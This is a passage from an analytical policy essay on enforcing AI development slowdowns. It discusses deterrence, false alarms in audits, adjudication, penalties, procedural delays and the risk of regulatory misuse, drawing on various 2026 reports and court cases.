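Its losses would also be lopsided. In Plan A's projection for 2040, China has 20% of the world's compute and the United States 35%. The reserves would leave China with about a tenth as much compute as the United States. A cheater that kept its chip plants and robots could rebuild quickly, so its rival would have to destroy those too, and by then they would make up most of the physical economy.

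Even an unlikely punishment can deter if it is severe enough. Suppose the cheater would lose ten times what it hoped to gain if its data centres were destroyed, and its rival had a 90% chance of detecting the cheating in time. By the deterrence condition, the rival would need to carry out the threat only slightly more than 11% of the time. This reasoning fails if the cheater expects a permanent advantage worth more than anything it could lose, or if it can copy its new model to a safe place before the rival destroys the data centres.

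Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction automatically when they detect a violation. That would remove the temptation to hesitate, but a false alarm could then wreck two economies before anyone checked it. Automatic orders would also conflict with the principle that humans should take part in military decisions, a principle Bessent said Trump and Xi had accepted.

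The plan does not treat the threat as reliable either, and one of its co-authors cites an estimate of about a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years. The plan accepts the growth in chips because it would let developers use safer but less efficient methods, and because governments can guard hardware more easily than ideas. Forethought leans towards stopping the growth of compute at first and letting software advance slowly, although better software could leak to secret projects. Governments could add chips later if the deal proved stable, but it would be much harder to persuade them to destroy data centres they had already paid for.

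## Why enforcement is harder to design than verification

Researchers have written far more about detecting violations of an AI agreement than about responding to them. Scher and Thiergart's 2024 survey of detection methods sets enforcement aside and assumes that governments strongly want to cooperate. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, also leaves out most forms of enforcement, which range from diplomacy and sanctions to war. Studying detection separately is sensible, since an engineer can improve a sensor without knowing how a government will respond to a violation.

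Harack and colleagues argue that enforcement choices change what inspectors have to verify. If chips refuse to run a job without a licence, inspectors can check the job before it starts instead of reconstructing it months later. The location of a data centre matters because a country leaving an agreement could seize the chips on its territory. The amount of evidence a government needs also depends on how it plans to respond. It can ask for an explanation on thin evidence, but it should want much more before it destroys a data centre.

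Verification is also unfinished. According to the Oxford report, states could not verify rules on data centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Engineers can at least test a sensor by trying to fool it, but there is no way to test in advance whether a president will shut down one of the country's most valuable companies.

### Disagreement over what is missing

In *Regulating AI Development*, the physicist Koonin (2026) argues that the structure of the technology defeats attempts to regulate its development, though he accepts rules on its use. He names three obstacles. Training leaves no physical signature like that of a nuclear programme, and the methods are public. Countries abandon commitments once the costs become visible, as they have with climate agreements, and the temptation to do so will grow as AI becomes more decisive in war. Finally, he thinks no government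 could indefinitely ask its voters to forgo better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development and higher crop yields, as restraint would require.

Koonin would accept measures short of a pace limit. AI companies would keep detailed safety records that a government body could inspect and use to require fixes. Governments would also strengthen their defences, keep the United States at the frontier, and seek narrow agreements on uses such as AI-designed biological weapons.

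Koonin overstates the first obstacle. He writes that for a determined developer "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice", citing a 70-billion-parameter model trained on a rented cluster. Meta trained a Llama 3 model of that size on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would occupy 1,000 H100s for about six months. At $2 per chip-hour, the bill would be roughly $9 million, and the cloud company would certainly notice the customer. Koonin's argument applies better to copying finished models and running small experiments. His other two obstacles concern enforcement and are harder to answer.

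AI Frontiers, in its case for whole-lab inspection, argues that a slowdown needs no new technology, only political will. In March 2026, the Technology Policy Institute's *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* had found many proposals "still searching for enforcement mechanisms" and blamed this more on a lack of analytical foundations, including a shared vocabulary, than on a lack of political will.

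Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify, report on and independently audit. The first part of their argument, *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, holds that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If they are right on both points, two of Koonin's obstacles are much smaller than he thinks. Somebody would still have to act when an audit finds a violation, and a choice that is rational for a country may not be rational for a company or a politician in it.

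Leicht thinks nobody yet knows what pacing would mean in practice. He distinguishes three mechanisms, which he would combine in sequence: input limits, which restrict resources such as compute; safety gates, which developers must pass before they continue; and speed limits, which allow only so much progress at a time. He expects American politicians to act fairly soon, with or without a deal with China. If no mechanism is ready by then, he thinks they will shut down a lab or two, or ban new models. Khan's commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) supports Leicht's worry. Khan found that OpenAI's proposal gave far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on measurement methods, thresholds or assessors.

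AI Frontiers is probably right that willing governments could learn a lot quickly. But a government willing to sign an agreement may not be willing to punish a violation years later, and a company or rival state will plan accordingly.

### A finding needs an accepted judge

An auditor can establish which jobs a company's chips ran. Someone must then judge whether those jobs broke the rule, and that judgement settles the dispute only if the losing side accepts the judge's authority.

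Even a good detection system can leave doubt about whether a breach occurred. Suppose companies break a cap in 5% of months, and an audit raises an alarm in 90% of those months but also in 5% of compliant months. After an alarm, the chance of a real breach is only about 49%, because compliant months are far more common. A second, independent check of the same quality would raise it to 94% if it also raised an alarm, but would take more time. Someone has to decide how likely a breach must be to justify a warning, a fine, a forced halt or, between rival states, what might be an act of war.

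Within one country, this objection is weaker than it looks, because companies already accept court rulings on difficult technical disputes over patents and tax. Clear standards would leave even less to dispute. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have federal agencies publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, with required safeguards for each level. It borrows the idea from the categories for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, and warns that without such standards examiners have nothing to enforce.

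States have also occasionally created a body to judge their disputes, but a powerful member can accept such a body when it signs and disable it later. A World Trade Organization panel's ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, votes to reject it, so the loser has no veto. This system worked fairly well for two decades. Then the United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and since December 2019 a losing country has been able to stall a ruling by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case.

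### The gain may exceed any penalty

To deter cheating, the expected penalty has to exceed the gain, but a company cannot lose more than it is worth. A company worth $1 trillion might face a 90% chance of detection and a 20% chance that the authority then acts. Even a fine equal to the company's entire value would then have an expected cost of only $180 billion. If the company's leaders expected a breach to add more than 18% to its value, no fine would deter them.

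A court order that stops the work early, as under SB 27, or a prison sentence, as under the Sanders bill, might still deter them. Neither works against foreign governments, which Koonin expects to be the most tempted.

The best reply is that cheating may be worth less than it seems. Babic and Wong (Fortune, 2026) compare AI competition to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who expects the other to cooperate does best by cooperating too, unlike a player in a prisoner's dilemma.

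Whether the United States and China need the threat of a penalty to comply depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is. In Gan's payoffs, a country gets 2.5 if both comply and 3.2 if it cheats undetected. Suppose the cheater might also lose control of its own AI, and would then get 0. If a country puts that chance above about 22%, it expects less than 2.5 from cheating and will comply without any threat. Verification would still be useful, to reassure each country that the other was complying. But a government that puts the chance at 2% expects about 3.1 from cheating, so only a penalty will deter it. Inspectors can count a country's chips, but they cannot check what its leaders believe about the risk.

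### Punishment also hurts the punisher

A government that halts a leading AI company also hurts that company's customers, which may include its own agencies, and may fall behind a foreign rival. Iklé expected injured countries to hesitate for similar reasons. Koonin adds that the people who would object to restraint include doctors, farmers and teachers, who are much harder for a politician to ignore than weapons makers.

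A well-designed penalty could avoid some of this harm. An order to stop capability research would leave existing models running and could free chips for customers. Doctors would keep their current tools but wait longer for better ones. The delay would still do harm if the better tools would have saved lives, but it is easier to defend than switching off a service people rely on.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the geopolitical downside is also smaller than people assume. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and this advantage should matter more as AI does more of the research. On this view, the US government could restrain its own companies with little or no loss of overall speed.

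Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies stayed separate. A rough calculation suggests that this objection is serious. If China has 1 unit of compute and five American companies have 1.8 units each, a 15% research cap would let each company use 0.27 units for capability research. A single Chinese project that spent 66% of the country's compute on research would use 0.66 units, about two and a half times as much as any one American company. The five companies together could use 1.35 units, so the United States would keep its advantage only if they shared their results, which antitrust law and commercial rivalry discourage.

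Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so a domestic limit would eventually need the support of an international agreement. The United States would then have to be willing to punish China as well as its own companies.

### Procedures can outlast the breach

Harack and colleagues separate four moments in an agreement: when a party applies the rule, when it commits to a record of what it did, when the other side checks the record, and when enforcement follows. The inspecting party wants short gaps between these moments, but the inspected party often prefers longer ones because its secrets lose value with age.

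Ordinary legal procedure makes the gaps even longer. Suppose a breach is discovered 45 days after it begins, the average wait for a quarterly report. A 30-day investigation, a 60-day hearing and a 90-day appeal would bring the total to 225 days, or about seven and a half months. In Gan's example a cheating country catches up in 8.6 months, so about five weeks would remain to make the violator stop.

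*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes faster reporting, with developers filing confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated AI research and reporting any material change within four business days. That could remove most of the first 45 days, but only if a company reported its own breach. Leicht asks what might go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027.

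Governments can also act first and hold the hearing afterwards. In March 2023 California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank two days after the bank announced heavy losses. In June 2026 the Trump administration in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models without first persuading a court, and it also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. So governments can act quickly when officials already know about a problem and consider it urgent. But a bank run and a product release are visible, whereas a breach of a research limit would happen inside the company.

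Koonin doubts that the banking example applies to AI at all. A bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, which gives its supervisors leverage, but an AI company that found supervision intolerable could move abroad or publish its models. He underrates how much a frontier developer depends on particular chips, power supplies and data centres, which it cannot move quickly. The threat to publish a model is more worrying, because no court could reverse publication.

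### A violator keeps what it has learned

As with arms control violations, a company ordered to return to compliance would still know any better training method it had discovered during an illegal experiment.

In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete the facial recognition models it had developed with customers' photos. A regulator could also make a company delete a model that broke a pace limit, but this would help only partly, because the engineers would still know how to build the next one. Making the company publish its method would remove its advantage over rivals, but it would also speed up everyone else.

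A regulator could instead lower the violator's limit. If the illegal work made each unit of research compute 30% more productive, cutting the company's limit from 15% to 11.5% would slow its research to roughly its earlier speed. That would be fairer than publication, but someone would have to measure the gain, and the company would claim it was small.

The best counterargument is that knowledge in this industry loses its value quickly. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so an illegal discovery may give only a short advantage. This argument is persuasive for ordinary improvements under a domestic cap, but less so for a discovery that speeds up all later research, or under a near-total halt, when rivals that obey the rules may not find the same method for years.

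### Strong powers invite misuse

A regulator able to stop a company within days could also use that power to punish it for its politics. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk shows why companies worry about this. The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

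In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a designation parallel to the Pentagon's, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

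The government's position has some merit, since a military has good reason to avoid depending on a supplier that might change or withhold its product. But every AI developer can influence its own models, so the government could apply the same reasoning to any company that fell out with the Pentagon. A threat to stop a company's training run would be stronger than a threat to withdraw military business, and might make the company accept contract terms it would otherwise refuse. Companies that fear this have reason to oppose an effective regulator even if they favour slower development.

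Withholding formal enforcement powers would not prevent arbitrary action, because governments already use informal ones. The administration acted against the Mythos-class models and GPT-5.6 in June, before Congress had passed any law on frontier AI. A statute that named the permitted grounds for action, required published reasons and guaranteed a quick hearing could make arbitrary action harder. These protections would slow enforcement, and a court that defers to the executive on national security may not apply them strictly.

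### Designs that could narrow the gap

An automatic penalty takes effect when a measurement crosses a line, so it doesn't depend on an official being willing to impose it. Congress passed a similar rule for banks in 1991, after regulators had let insolvent savings banks stay open for years. When a bank's capital falls to 2% of its assets, regulators generally have 90 days to take it over. But this trigger measured the wrong thing in the case of Silicon Valley Bank. The rules let the bank leave large losses on its bonds out of the calculation, so it still counted as well capitalised shortly before it failed.

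False alarms also make enforcement hard to design. If five AI companies each file a report every two weeks, a regulator receives 130 reports a year. If 1% of reports trigger a false alarm, automatic penalties would have about a 73% chance of wrongly punishing at least one company each year. An automatic penalty should therefore be easy to reverse, such as a two-week stop to capability research while a judge hears the case. Automatic destruction or a multibillion-dollar fine would need far more reliable measurements than anyone has achieved.

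Licences that expire by default put the burden of delay on the company. A company could do capability research only while it held a licence, which might expire every 30 days unless an auditor confirmed that the company was complying. Missing or ambiguous evidence would stop the research, whereas under OpenAI's proposal for testing new models, a company can go ahead if the government misses a deadline. Thirty days is also about a ninth of the 8.6 months in Gan's example, which leaves time for further action.

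The same default would stop lawful work whenever the regulator was short of staff, and a hostile official could harm a company by failing to renew its licence. A paper licence also would not stop a secret project that never applied for one. Chips that check for a licence themselves would help, but Harack and colleagues expect manufacturers to need at least a few years to build the feature into new chips and replace existing ones.

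A supplier can stop delivering chips without anyone first establishing whether a particular training run broke the limit, which is partly why AI Frontiers names export controls as a fallback if a country refuses inspectors. The penalty takes effect slowly, though. A developer that would normally triple its compute in a year would still have about 76% of its planned compute three months after deliveries stopped, and a third after a year. The cut-off would also affect hospitals and universities that had broken no rule. The United States and its allies hold most of the power to cut off supply, so China could not rely on it to enforce an American promise.

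Limits that take little judgement to apply, such as a ceiling on training compute, leave less room for argument and favouritism. Scher and Thiergart use such a ceiling in their analysis as a stand-in for danger because the science of safety is too immature to support a more accurate rule. They warn that several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a forbidden run. Harack and colleagues plan for a worse case, in which training spread over many sites loses almost no efficiency and inspectors have to cover small data centres too.

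Leicht says input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but he thinks companies could game them fairly easily. A simple limit also goes out of date as methods improve. Someone then has to decide how far to tighten it, which brings back the arguments about danger that people avoided by choosing a simple number. Legislators could reduce this problem by writing scheduled cuts into the original rule, for example lowering a compute ceiling by a third each year unless a public vote stopped it. If algorithms improved more slowly than legislators had assumed, the cuts would restrict research more than intended.
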